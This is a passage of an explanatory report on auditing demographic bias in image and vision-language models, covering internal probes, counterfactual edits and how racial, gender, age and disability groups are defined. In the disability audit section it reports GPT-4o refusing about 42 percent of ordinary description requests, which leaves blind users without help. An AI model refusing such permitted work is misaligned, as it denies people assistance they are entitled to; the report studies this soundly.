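Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured what the models had encoded before they answered, using a method that needs no training. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through its layers. At each layer, the researchers translated these lists into the space of the model's word embeddings and found the 20 nearest words among a set of male and female terms. If 15 of the 20 were female, the patch scored (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 (male) to 1 (female). A picture's score was the average over the 5 percent of its patches with the strongest scores. Pictures without people scored close to zero.

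For florists and hairdressers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers and then dropped sharply near the end, and the models usually answered "male". For firefighters, the scores leaned male through all the layers. The researchers found no occupation with the reverse pattern, where the scores leaned male inside the models but most answers were "female". They conclude that the later layers suppress female associations. A milder drop also appeared in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training cannot be the only cause.

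The drop in patch scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drop in the final layer cannot change the model's answer. Models of this type produce their answer from the numbers at the last position of the prompt, and the picture patches in the final layer no longer affect those numbers. A drop in earlier layers could change the answer. The method also depends on the translation into word embeddings, which may be unreliable in early layers.

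There is better evidence that the middle layers affect the answer, because the researchers changed the signals in them. Removing the gender signal from the patches in those layers made "female" answers less common. Adding a female signal turned a "male" answer into "female", while adding a random signal did not. So the models use this information, but it remains unclear how they lose some of it before answering.

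Clothing also affected the scores. Changing only the color of a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the nurse's female score. Counterfactual images use the same method, but change only the group that the person belongs to.

### Changing a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model calculates at each layer while it processes an input. Changing them and checking the output can show whether a part of the model affects the answer, which a probe cannot show.

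In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) measured bias inside a zero-shot classifier for 42 occupations. The classifier labelled 78.2 percent of female doctors and 39.4 percent of male doctors as nurses. Its image network has 384 attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of a picture. The researchers looked for heads whose output was closer to words for a gender than to words for the occupation, and chose four. They then replaced the output of each of the four with its average over all pictures, which removes anything specific to an individual picture.

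The measure of bias was Cramér's V, which is 0 if men and women in the same occupation receive the same mix of labels and 1 if the mixes are as different as possible. Replacing the four heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly raised accuracy. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have this effect. The four heads therefore contribute to the bias, but about 95 percent of it remained without them. The reduction may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the selection thresholds using the same pictures. The results for age were weaker and less consistent.

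Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the activations of whole layers in models that answer questions about images. For a photograph of a female nurse, for example, they first ask the model whether there is a female nurse in the photo and record the activations at one layer. They then ask about a male nurse, but replace that layer's activations with a mixture of 40 percent from the first question and 60 percent from the second. The more this changes the model's tendency to answer "yes", the more the layer contributes to the effect of the gender word. They repeat this for other layers.

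In one version of LLaVA, replacing the first language layer accounted for 33 percent of the gender word's total effect, and replacing the last accounted for 65 percent. The percentages do not add up to 100 because the researchers tested each layer separately.

Much of this effect may not be bias. The photograph stays the same and only the question changes, so a model that answered perfectly would say "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and the gender word would have a large effect in that model too. The figures for the image layers, around 34 percent, are also hard to explain. LLaVA processes the picture before the question, so those activations should be identical for both questions and replacing them should change nothing.

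Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their method finds the best places to reduce bias. They weakened six layers, one at a time, and report a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's measured effect and the resulting change in the bias score. The six pairs of values they list give a correlation of about −0.2 if one uses the size of each effect. With so few layers, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Some of the changes in the bias score may also have come from damage to the model's ability to process images.

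### Does internal bias predict what a model does?

If people use the embeddings directly, an internal association can affect the results. An image search returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's, and CLIP chooses labels in much the same way.

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly bias inside a model correlates with bias in its results, using two CLIP models and BLIP-2. In one experiment, they took 1,000 pictures of faces from each of six groups, such as Black women. They compared each picture's similarity to 25 very positive words with its similarity to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest words from a list of about 20,000 and averaged how positive those words were. Across 114 similar analyses, the average correlation between the internal measure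 and the retrieved results was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

These correlations are less impressive than they sound, partly because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. A picture close to the 25 most negative words will naturally retrieve other negative words. Of the 114 analyses, 42 were baselines that did not test for an association between a group and positive or negative content, though the rest gave similar correlations. Each correlation also compares items within one group, such as 1,000 pictures of Black women, so it does not show that a model with a larger internal gap between groups treats those groups more differently. The study by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues does compare many models, but it relates internal bias to accuracy on standard tasks, not to biased results.

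A null result inside a model doesn't guarantee unbiased output either. The end of iGPT's network showed little bias in the association test. But when Steed and Caliskan had the model complete portraits cropped below the neck, 52.5 percent of the completed images of women showed a bikini or low-cut top, while 7.5 percent of those of men showed a bare chest or low-cut top. These figures come from only five faces of each gender, with eight completions per face.

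The link is much weaker after finetuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of pictures for a particular task. Ranjit and colleagues measured associations between gender and objects in six models before and after this step. After finetuning on the COCO collection, CLIP's ranking of associations had a correlation of 0.87 with its original ranking, while the correlation for the small model ResNet18 was 0.07. After finetuning on the larger Open Images collection, CLIP's correlation was 0.65. Developers therefore can't assume that finetuning will preserve the original associations or remove them. Both measurements are taken inside the model, so they don't directly measure bias in the labels it assigns.

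Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) compared internal bias with task performance in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*. They hid gendered words in captions, had three families of models fill them in, and measured how much the answers exaggerated the links between gender and objects in the training data. This measure did not predict how much the models exaggerated such links after finetuning to answer questions about pictures or match pictures with text. But extra training on captions with words like "woman" changed to "person" narrowed the performance gaps between groups on some tasks.

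The most direct test is an experiment by Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They built a biased starting model by training it to tell men from women in CelebA, and three less biased ones by training them on hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then finetuned all four to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures each time, and measured bias by comparing false positive rates for women and men. The classifier that started from the gender model was more biased than the others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes.

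The starting model mattered more when an attribute was hard to see or strongly linked to gender in the finetuning pictures, and when there were few of those pictures. For earrings, the extra bias disappeared with around 512 pictures, but for bags under the eyes it took around 4,096. The mix of pictures also had a large effect. In one case, raising women's share of the pictures with the attribute from 20 to 30 percent cut the bias almost in half without reducing performance. A test of the starting model's embeddings would have given the same result for both mixes.

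## How can an audit separate a person's group from clothing, background and pose?

An auditor can change one thing in a picture, such as the background or the face, and keep the rest the same. These tests show that a background, a haircut or a smile can change a model's output considerably, and that some gaps between groups remain even when only the face differs. But few edits change exactly one thing, and the size and even the direction of a gap can depend on how the auditor asks the question.

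### What else differs between pictures of women and men

In ordinary photographs, a person's group often correlates with clothing, setting, lighting and distance from the camera, so a gap between groups may come from any of these. Statisticians call this confounding. The South African check in Gender Shades controlled for differences between countries' photographs, but not for differences in hair or makeup.

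To find out how far the problem extends, Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's gender labels from images with most of the picture removed, using two popular datasets, COCO and OpenImages (*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, 2023). The table gives each classifier's AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| What the classifier received | COCO | OpenImages |
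|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93 | 81 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75 | 63 |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 71 | 63 |
| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58 | 62 |
| Only the picture's average colour | 58 | 59 |

A picture's average colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue. It probably works as a predictor of gender because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin. In COCO, women fill 18 percent of the picture on average and men 13 percent.

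An AUC of 58 is not much better than guessing, and a classifier with a different task may not use the same clues. But the results suggest that auditors are unlikely to find ordinary photographs of women and men that match in every other respect. Hiding the person does not solve the problem either. When Meister and colleagues examined a method that learns to erase signs of gender from a picture, 77 percent of the pixels it removed were in the background.

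### The same people on eight backgrounds

An audit can use composite pictures to show the same person against different backgrounds. In *To "See" is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) cut out the 597 portraits from their earlier study of tagging services and pasted each one onto photographs of eight empty places, four stereotypically associated with women and four with men. In December 2019 they ran the resulting 4,776 pictures through five commercial taggers. They counted a person as labelled a woman if the tagger used more feminine than masculine tags.

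The table shows some results for the two taggers that most consistently recognised both the place and the person's gender. The portraits show 307 women and 290 men.

| Background | Clarifai: women | Clarifai: men | Clarifai: neither | Amazon: women | Amazon: men | Amazon: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 128 | 359 | 110 | 329 | 67 | 201 |
| Wedding dress shop | 370 | 115 | 112 | 9 | 46 | 542 |
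| Mechanic's garage | 17 | 404 | 176 | 0 | 208 | 389 |
| Sports bar | 250 | 307 | 40 | 31 | 43 | 523 |

Every row uses the same faces, so the background must have caused the changes. The published accuracy scores imply that Clarifai recognised about 298 of the 307 women in the wedding dress shop, but also labelled about 72 men as women. In the garage it recognised at most 17 of the women, or 6 percent.

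Confounding can therefore hide a gap as well as create one. Suppose an auditor's pictures showed women only in the wedding dress shop and men only in the garage. By the same arithmetic, Clarifai would classify 97 percent of the women and 99 percent of the men correctly, and the auditor would not see that it fails on women in garages.

Stereotypes explain only part of the pattern. Crowd workers rated the sports bar as masculine, yet Clarifai labelled people as women almost twice as often there as on a white background. Barlas and colleagues used only one photograph of each place, so its colours or lighting may have mattered as much as the kind of place it showed. Taggers also return a limited number of tags, and a busy background leaves fewer for the person. This probably explains why Amazon's service used so few gender tags in these places and IBM's used none in five of the eight.

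### Changing only the skin colour

Gender Shades did not establish whether darker skin itself caused the errors on darker-skinned women. Researchers at IBM, which made one of the three products it tested, tried to find out by changing only skin colour. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) assembled a close copy of the Gender Shades set of parliamentary portraits. They lightened the skin of darker-skinned people, darkened that of lighter-skinned people, and ran the edited pictures through IBM's classifier.

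Lightening the skin corrected the label for 5 of 212 darker-skinned women with one editing method and for 9 with a second, more realistic one. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and two with the second. The classifier had mislabelled only about 35 of the darker-skinned women before editing, so the more realistic method corrected roughly a quarter of those errors. The researchers' conclusion that skin colour has a minimal effect therefore fits the results for lighter-skinned women better than those for darker-skinned women.

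Hair length also mattered. The classifier was right about 75 percent of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92 percent of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90 and 99.5 percent. Short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women, at 72 percent compared with 46 percent. These figures imply that if 46 percent of both groups had had short hair, the gap in accuracy would have shrunk from about 15 percentage points to 11. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and these still did much worse on darker-skinned women, so hair length, like skin colour, seems to explain only part of the gap.

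### Generated faces

It is hard to change only the length of someone's hair in a photograph, so *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used an image generator, which turns a long list of numbers into a face. Annotators rated 5,000 random faces for features such as age, skin colour and hair length, and the researchers used the ratings to work out which changes in the numbers altered each feature. At first, shortening the hair also made a face more masculine, so they adjusted the changes until each affected the other features as little as possible.

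They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated these faces too, and the researchers treated the annotators' judgement of gender as correct, even when it differed from the gender they had meant to generate.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained and tested two gender classifiers. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, accuracy varied with hair length, makeup, facial hair and age, but almost not at all with skin colour. They conclude that a bias related to hair length had looked like a bias against darker-skinned women when classifiers were tested on the portraits.

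The generator's mistakes weaken that conclusion. When it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier could recognise her as a woman from the earrings, which would hide any difficulty with darker skin. The generator also gave some men beards when it lengthened their hair, which may be why long hair did not increase the errors on men. IBM's cropped photographs also suggest that hair length is not the whole explanation. The researchers were affiliated with Amazon, whose gender classifier had done badly on these portraits in the 2018 re-audit.

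Generated faces can also show how much a person's group matters compared with features that audits usually ignore. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 18,000 faces from a study of face matching, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang and colleagues, 2023). That study turned each of 100 starting faces into an Asian, a Black and a White man and woman, then varied the age, smile, lighting and pose. Human annotators checked the edits.

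The researchers measured how much closer each face's embedding was to a text such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to "a photo of a person". Smiling changed these scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. If one group smiles more in an ordinary photo collection, an auditor could therefore mistake the effect of smiling for an effect of the group.

Of the six groups, CLIP gave Black women the lowest competence scores when they frowned and the highest when they smiled most. Their scores also changed with age in unusual ways, but this pattern did not appear in two collections of real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences between the real photographs hid it. Alternatively, the generator could have created the pattern, for example by ageing Black women's faces differently from other groups' faces, although the annotators'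 ratings gave no sign of this.

### Editing only the face in real photographs

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, kept the realism of ordinary pictures by starting from 48 photographs of people in six occupations (CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). They used a Google image model to redraw each face as a man and a woman of each of five races, and told it to leave the clothes, pose, background, expression and approximate age unchanged. The resulting set, FOCUS, contains 480 counterfactual images covering ten groups.

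The team gave five vision-language models three tasks. In the first, they showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, or which it would be more comfortable asking for directions. They asked about each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent answers. They dropped 19 percent of the pairs, mostly because a model refused to answer.

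Ten groups form 45 pairings. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often the more successful group in each pairing won, averaged over all 45. A model with no preferences would score between 55 and 60 percent by chance, because each pairing has at most 48 comparisons.

| | Earns more | Better educated | More comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 92 | 68 |
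| GPT-5 | 92 | 89 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88 | 75 | 79 |

The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. When choosing the higher earner, they often chose White men over other groups and rarely chose Black women over anyone.

In the second task, a model received one picture and picked a salary bracket or an education level. All four models in the table gave men higher salaries. On education, GPT-5 favoured women, although it had tended to favour men when it compared two pictures. Two auditors who each used only one of these tasks could therefore have reported opposite biases for the same model and photographs.

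The two tasks also differed in their instructions, which may explain some of the reversal. The first told the models to imitate how people might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes, so its results partly measure what a model has learned about other people's prejudices. The second asked for an answer based on the person's appearance.

In the third task, which was closer to a real decision, a model recommended a salary based on a picture, an occupation and a short biography. The researchers combined every picture with 50 biographies for its occupation, which made 24,000 cases. Llama's recommendations differed significantly by race in all six occupations. For GPT-5, the researchers ran 18 tests, covering race, gender and the combination of the two in each occupation. Only one was significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as chance would produce. Gemini had six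 significant results.

Chen and colleagues conclude that disparities persist when only the face changes. The forced choices strongly support this conclusion, but GPT-5's salary recommendations provide very little support. When GPT-5 was given a biography, its near-uniform preferences about income were barely reflected in the salaries it recommended. A few extreme salaries can make a small effect hard to detect, so one may still exist.

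The researchers also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs. They measured how much each group's mix of answers differed from the overall mix. For salary, the difference was smaller on FOCUS for every group, and for Middle Eastern people it fell from 25.8 to 2.1. For education, the difference was larger on FOCUS for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Background and clothing probably caused part of the salary differences on VisBias, but the two sets show different people, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

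### How clean are the edits?

Chen and colleagues found that the edits changed pixels inside the face about six times as much as those outside it. The expression still changed in 12 percent of the pictures, and the instructions allowed a new hairstyle if the face would otherwise look odd. GPT-4o's labels matched the intended race and gender in 97.9 percent of the pictures it checked. A model also assessed the expressions, so neither check shows how people would perceive the faces.

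Changing only the face can also put a woman's face on a man's body, in a man's clothes. In the second task, the salary gap between men and women was about a third larger when the face and body did not match, but there was still a gap when they matched.

The choice of editing software raises a more serious doubt. The researchers remade a quarter of the pictures with an OpenAI image model and repeated the second task. For GPT-5, the direction of the gender gap in salary was the same with both editors in every comparison. For Gemini, it was the same in only half of them, the rate expected by chance. This may be because the check used just two photographs per occupation. The overall mix of answers changed less, but an auditor who wants to know which gender a model favours should not rely on a single editor.

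### Can an auditor switch a person's race or gender?

Some philosophers and legal scholars think that counterfactual tests have a problem even when the edits are perfect, because the tests assume that race or gender is a feature that can be changed while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what racial and gender groups are.

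A well-known example comes from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 percent of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments. It arose because women more often applied to departments that had few places relative to the number of applicants. A standard causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through the choice of department, and treats only the direct effect as discrimination. This analysis has to suppose that an applicant's sex could change while the choice of department stayed the same.

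Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Without these effects, only a bodily trait is left, and that trait alone does not explain why sex discrimination is wrong. Applied to photographs, the argument is that hair, makeup and dress are part of what makes someone a woman or a man in other people's eyes, so a test that holds them constant no longer compares women with men in the usual sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the criticism to most interpretations of classic audit studies, such as those in which researchers send employers matching CVs under different names.

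*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing work in philosophy and social science. It warns that counterfactual tests of social categories can mislead people in high-stakes uses, but it proposes principles for using the tests rather than rejecting them.

Auditors can reply that they are testing only how a model responds to visible cues. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that a generated face has no gender. People call the Venus de Milo female even though it is marble, and a classifier is only meant to predict that kind of judgement. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their findings to visible presentation and to their own editing procedure.

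An experiment that changes only the face is convincing when it finds a gap, but less so when it finds none. If a model recommends a lower salary after only the face has changed, the face made the difference, and people can object to that without a theory of race or gender. But suppose a classifier does equally well on lighter and darker skin once hair length is the same, and often fails on women with short hair. In the portraits that IBM's researchers used, 72 percent of the darker-skinned women had short hair, so the classifier would still fail more of them. The experiment doesn't show whether short hair should be treated as a distraction from the comparison or as part of how these women appear in the world.

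The two kinds of test also suggest different repairs. Results from the parliamentary portraits suggest adding more darker-skinned women to the training pictures, while results from Balakrishnan and colleagues' generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race. A developer needs controlled pictures to remove the cause of the errors, but measuring how often a product fails darker-skinned women requires photographs of them as they usually look.

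## Which groups of people should be compared?

The right groups depend on the harm the auditor is looking for. If people may be treated worse because of how they look, the auditor needs to know the race or gender an onlooker would see. If a system may be misgendering people, only those people can supply the correct label. If the camera may be causing the errors, skin colour matters more than race. Each grouping hides some differences between people, and datasets that use the same names for racial groups do not always put the same people in them.

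| Grouping | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Race as onlookers see it | Unequal treatment along the lines on which people discriminate | Differences within a race, and people who fit no category |
| Skin type or measured colour | Errors linked to exposure and contrast | Errors linked to hair or the shape of the face |
| Perceived gender | Whether a classifier agrees with onlookers | Errors on people whom onlookers also misgender |
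| Self-reported gender | Misgendering | Which visible features caused it |
| Age bands | Worse results for the young or the old | Differences within a band |
| Country or region | Effects of local objects, homes and cameras | Ethnic and income differences within the country |
| Disability | Demeaning or speculative descriptions | Disabilities that a picture does not show, unless somebody records them |

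### What "race" can mean

An audit that compares racial groups can define race in several ways. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) distinguish the race people name when asked an open question, the race they select on a form, the race others think they are, the race they believe others think they are, and physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. These can differ for the same person. In some health studies, for example, the race people reported did not match the race in their medical records.

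Each measure of race suits a different question. Self-reported race works for tracking rates of disease, while the race that others perceive is a better guide to discrimination in public places. A mismatched measure can understate a disparity. If an image tagger demeans people who look Black, an audit that uses self-reported race will put some of those people in other groups, making the measured gap smaller.

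Gender Shades grouped people by skin type instead of race, which Buolamwini and Gebru consider too imprecise for audits that use pictures. They think race suits audits of other data, such as the records that courts use to predict reoffending.

But skin type doesn't capture other facial features. A light-skinned Korean and a light-skinned Swede can have the same skin type, so a classifier that failed only on East Asian faces might show no gap between skin types. Gender Shades could not have exposed such a fault either, because its portraits came only from African and Nordic parliaments.

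### Measuring skin colour

The Fitzpatrick scale, which Gender Shades used, describes how skin reacts to sunlight, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) objects that the scale was made for Caucasian skin. Buolamwini and Gebru call it a starting point and concede that it is skewed, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people, especially those with darker skin, find the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than other scales.

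The Fitzpatrick scale is hard to apply to photographs because it depends partly on how somebody tans, which photographs rarely show. It also takes hair and eye colour into account. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) describe people with very light skin whom annotators placed in type II instead of type I because of their dark hair. The three annotators, who were not experts, agreed so rarely on types III and IV that the researchers merged the two. Gender Shades drew its line between "lighter" and "darker" skin between those same two types. That probably did little harm, because it sampled countries whose populations are near the ends of the range, but in a more mixed population many people would be close to the line.

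The main replacement is the Monk Skin Tone scale, named after the sociologist Ellis Monk. It has ten tones, and Google released it in 2022, according to *Skin Deep* (2023). Annotators match what they see to a tone, so they don't have to guess how the skin would tan, but they can still disagree. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) treats Monk's own ratings as the correct answers. Its reviewers had asked what qualifies anyone to set the correct answer for something the researchers call subjective. Lafargue and colleagues kept the Fitzpatrick scale partly because they found so many shades hard to divide into groups.

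A computer can also calculate skin tone from the pixels, as the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

Here L is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b measures how yellow or blue the colour is. Skin with L = 70 and b = 20 has an angle of 45 degrees, and darker skin has a lower angle. The calculation removes the annotator's judgement but not the effect of lighting. If a dimmer photograph of the same person lowered L to 55 and left b unchanged, the angle would fall to 14 degrees. A single angle also can't fully describe skin colour. *Beyond Skin Tone* points out that two groups can have a similar tone but differ in other respects, such as hue.

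### Four datasets with the same racial categories

Auditors who use race often take the labels from an existing dataset. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether the race labels in four datasets used in fairness research are consistent with one another. The four datasets, BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW, all have categories for Asian, Black, South Asian and White faces, under these or similar names.

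Khan and Fu trained the same type of image classifier on 80 percent of the faces in each dataset, so that each classifier would learn that dataset's way of assigning race. The classifiers matched the labels on unused faces from their own dataset 81 to 93 percent of the time. On the other three datasets, their average accuracy was between 72 and 81 percent.

The researchers then had all four classifiers label the same faces and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when the classifiers agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The columns show which dataset the faces came from.

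| Category | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

If chance agreement is 25 percent, a kappa of 0.78 means that two of the classifiers give the same label to about 84 percent of the faces, and a kappa of 0.615 means about 71 percent.

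BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, and the classifiers kept disagreeing about the same people. Among people labelled White, they were most likely to agree on those who were blond. To see who else fitted the categories, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups from the web. They chose two groups for each racial category, from places far apart.

| Ethnic group | Region | Photographs | Agreement (kappa) |
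|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | South-East Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

In every pair, one group fits its category much better than the other. Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes. They suspect that the high agreement on Black faces reflects a narrow range of faces, perhaps because many pictures come from the United States, where most people of African descent have roots in West or Central Africa.

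The samples are small, and the researchers picked the pictures by hand, so the exact values mean little. But the differences within most pairs are too large to dismiss. It is less clear whether the datasets follow conflicting rules or lack certain kinds of faces. Khan and Fu favour conflicting rules, because three classifiers trained on separate thirds of one dataset usually agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets did. Yet three samples from one dataset will tend to lack the same kinds of faces, so the classifiers may agree because they make the same guesses about those faces.

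A result for "White" or "Asian" faces depends on the dataset. A developer who closes a gap on one dataset may find it again on another. A dataset with equal numbers in each racial category may still contain hardly any Ethiopians.

### Should auditors use racial categories at all?

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that designers face a dilemma. Racial categories rank people by status, so a system that uses them, even to make its results fairer, helps keep them in place. A system that ignores them will reproduce existing inequality without anyone measuring it. The categories are also unstable. In 1922 the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, because he was not white, even though it accepted that he was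 Caucasian.

Benthall and Haynes propose avoiding the dilemma with an algorithm that looks for segregation in where people live and whom they know, without using race labels. Designers would then make the system fair to the groups the algorithm found.

Hanna and colleagues agree with the criticism but reject the proposed solution. They argue that race, though a social invention, still affects how people are treated, and that replacing it with something similar doesn't address the problem. Groups found through housing segregation may not be useful for studying courts or employers. People would also interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results. Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories but want researchers to explain which version of race they measured, who assigned it and why.

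For image audits, Hanna and colleagues have the better case. An auditor who has only photographs usually knows nothing about the neighbours or friends of the people in them, so the alternative is rarely available. The Dollar Street audits, which group homes by income and location, come closest to it. Researchers also needed the race listed in patients' records to show that chest X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black patients. However, Khan and Fu's results support part of Benthall and Haynes's warning. Most of the datasets Khan and Fu tested reuse pictures from earlier collections, and each new dataset makes its categories look more like facts of nature.

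Other audits also reuse such categories. OpenAI used FairFace to test CLIP for bias. In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) object that FairFace's racial categories follow the US Census Bureau's classification, which may give the analysis an American slant. They add that "Indian" normally refers to a nationality. FairFace does not copy the census exactly, since it separates Indian faces from other Asian ones, but its categories would still be an odd way to group people in Brazil or Ethiopia.

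Mandal and colleagues grouped pictures by region instead. They translated "man" and "woman" into the main language of each of nine regions and searched Google as if from a country in that region, collecting 1,260 pictures. This avoids assigning a race to anyone, but a search from Kenya can return pictures of people from anywhere. The study also used only Kenya and South Africa to represent all of sub-Saharan Africa.

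### Gender and age

Most of the audits described so far compare women with men. Buolamwini and Gebru call this a "reductionist view of gender" that leaves out transgender identities. The companies whose products they tested had not explained whether "female" meant a person's sex or gender identity. Lafargue and colleagues also regret that their annotators could choose only between men and women.

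A gender classifier with two labels is wrong about every non-binary person, but an audit with the same two labels cannot record the error. If both the classifier and the annotators take a transgender woman for a man, an audit based on perceived gender counts the classifier's answer as correct, while one based on self-reported gender counts it as a mistake. Perceived gender is still the better choice for some questions, such as whether a filter flags people because they look feminine.

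Age has a true value, but auditors still have to decide where to divide it. FairFace's band for ages 10 to 19 mixes children with adults, so it cannot show whether a filter treats minors differently. Guessing the band from a picture is also unreliable. When Lafargue and colleagues ran two age classifiers on the same generated faces, the classifiers agreed on only 73 percent of them.

### An audit of disability

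Disability seldom appears in image audits, partly because many disabilities are invisible in a photograph. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by stating the disability in words. They asked 15 models to describe the person in each of 200 realistic computer-generated pictures of people at work or in everyday activities. They then asked nine more times about the same picture, each time adding that the person may have a certain type of disability.

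In the researchers' illustrative example, a person at a desk in a "calm, professional workspace" is described as "withdrawn and tense" once the request mentions a mental health disorder. Another language model compared each pair of descriptions, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of annotators with experience of disability. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which mentioning a disability led to speculation unsupported by the picture, pitying or deficit-focused language, or a full or partial refusal.

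| | Speculation | Pitying language | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| Grok-4 | 36.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Cohere Aya Vision | 75.3 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Speculation was common in most models, and pitying language was much rarer. GPT-4o's low rate of speculation may be partly due to its refusals, which can also leave a blind user without the description they wanted.

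The audit shows how models' descriptions change when the request mentions a disability, which may differ from how they change when the image shows a wheelchair or white cane. The request also invited speculation by asking the model to describe the person "considering they may have" the condition. The comparison request gave no personal detail, so some of the effect might come from adding any such detail. A third request, such as one mentioning that the person may have a twin, would help separate the effect of mentioning a disability from the effect of adding any personal detail.

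### Where group labels come from

An auditor can determine which group people in pictures belong to by asking them, hiring annotators or using another classifier. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, call self-reports the gold standard for race and ethnicity, but self-reports are often missing, and the people who don't answer may differ from those who do. Annotators can label any picture, but Khan and Fu cite research showing that people's own identity affects how they classify others. A classifier is the cheapest option for a large collection, but its accuracy varies with the attribute. On CelebA, Lafargue and colleagues used a gender classifier that was right 97 percent of the time, while the skin type classifier they built never exceeded 65 percent.

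Wrong group labels can shrink or widen the measured gap. In the invented example at the start of this report, a classifier missed 80 of 200 female doctors and 20 of 200 male doctors. Suppose the auditor mistakes some of the women for men. The table shows the percentage of doctors missed.

| Error in the group labels | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 of the missed women counted as men | 36.8 | 14.3 | 22.6 |
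| 30 of the recognised women counted as men | 47.1 | 8.7 | 38.4 |

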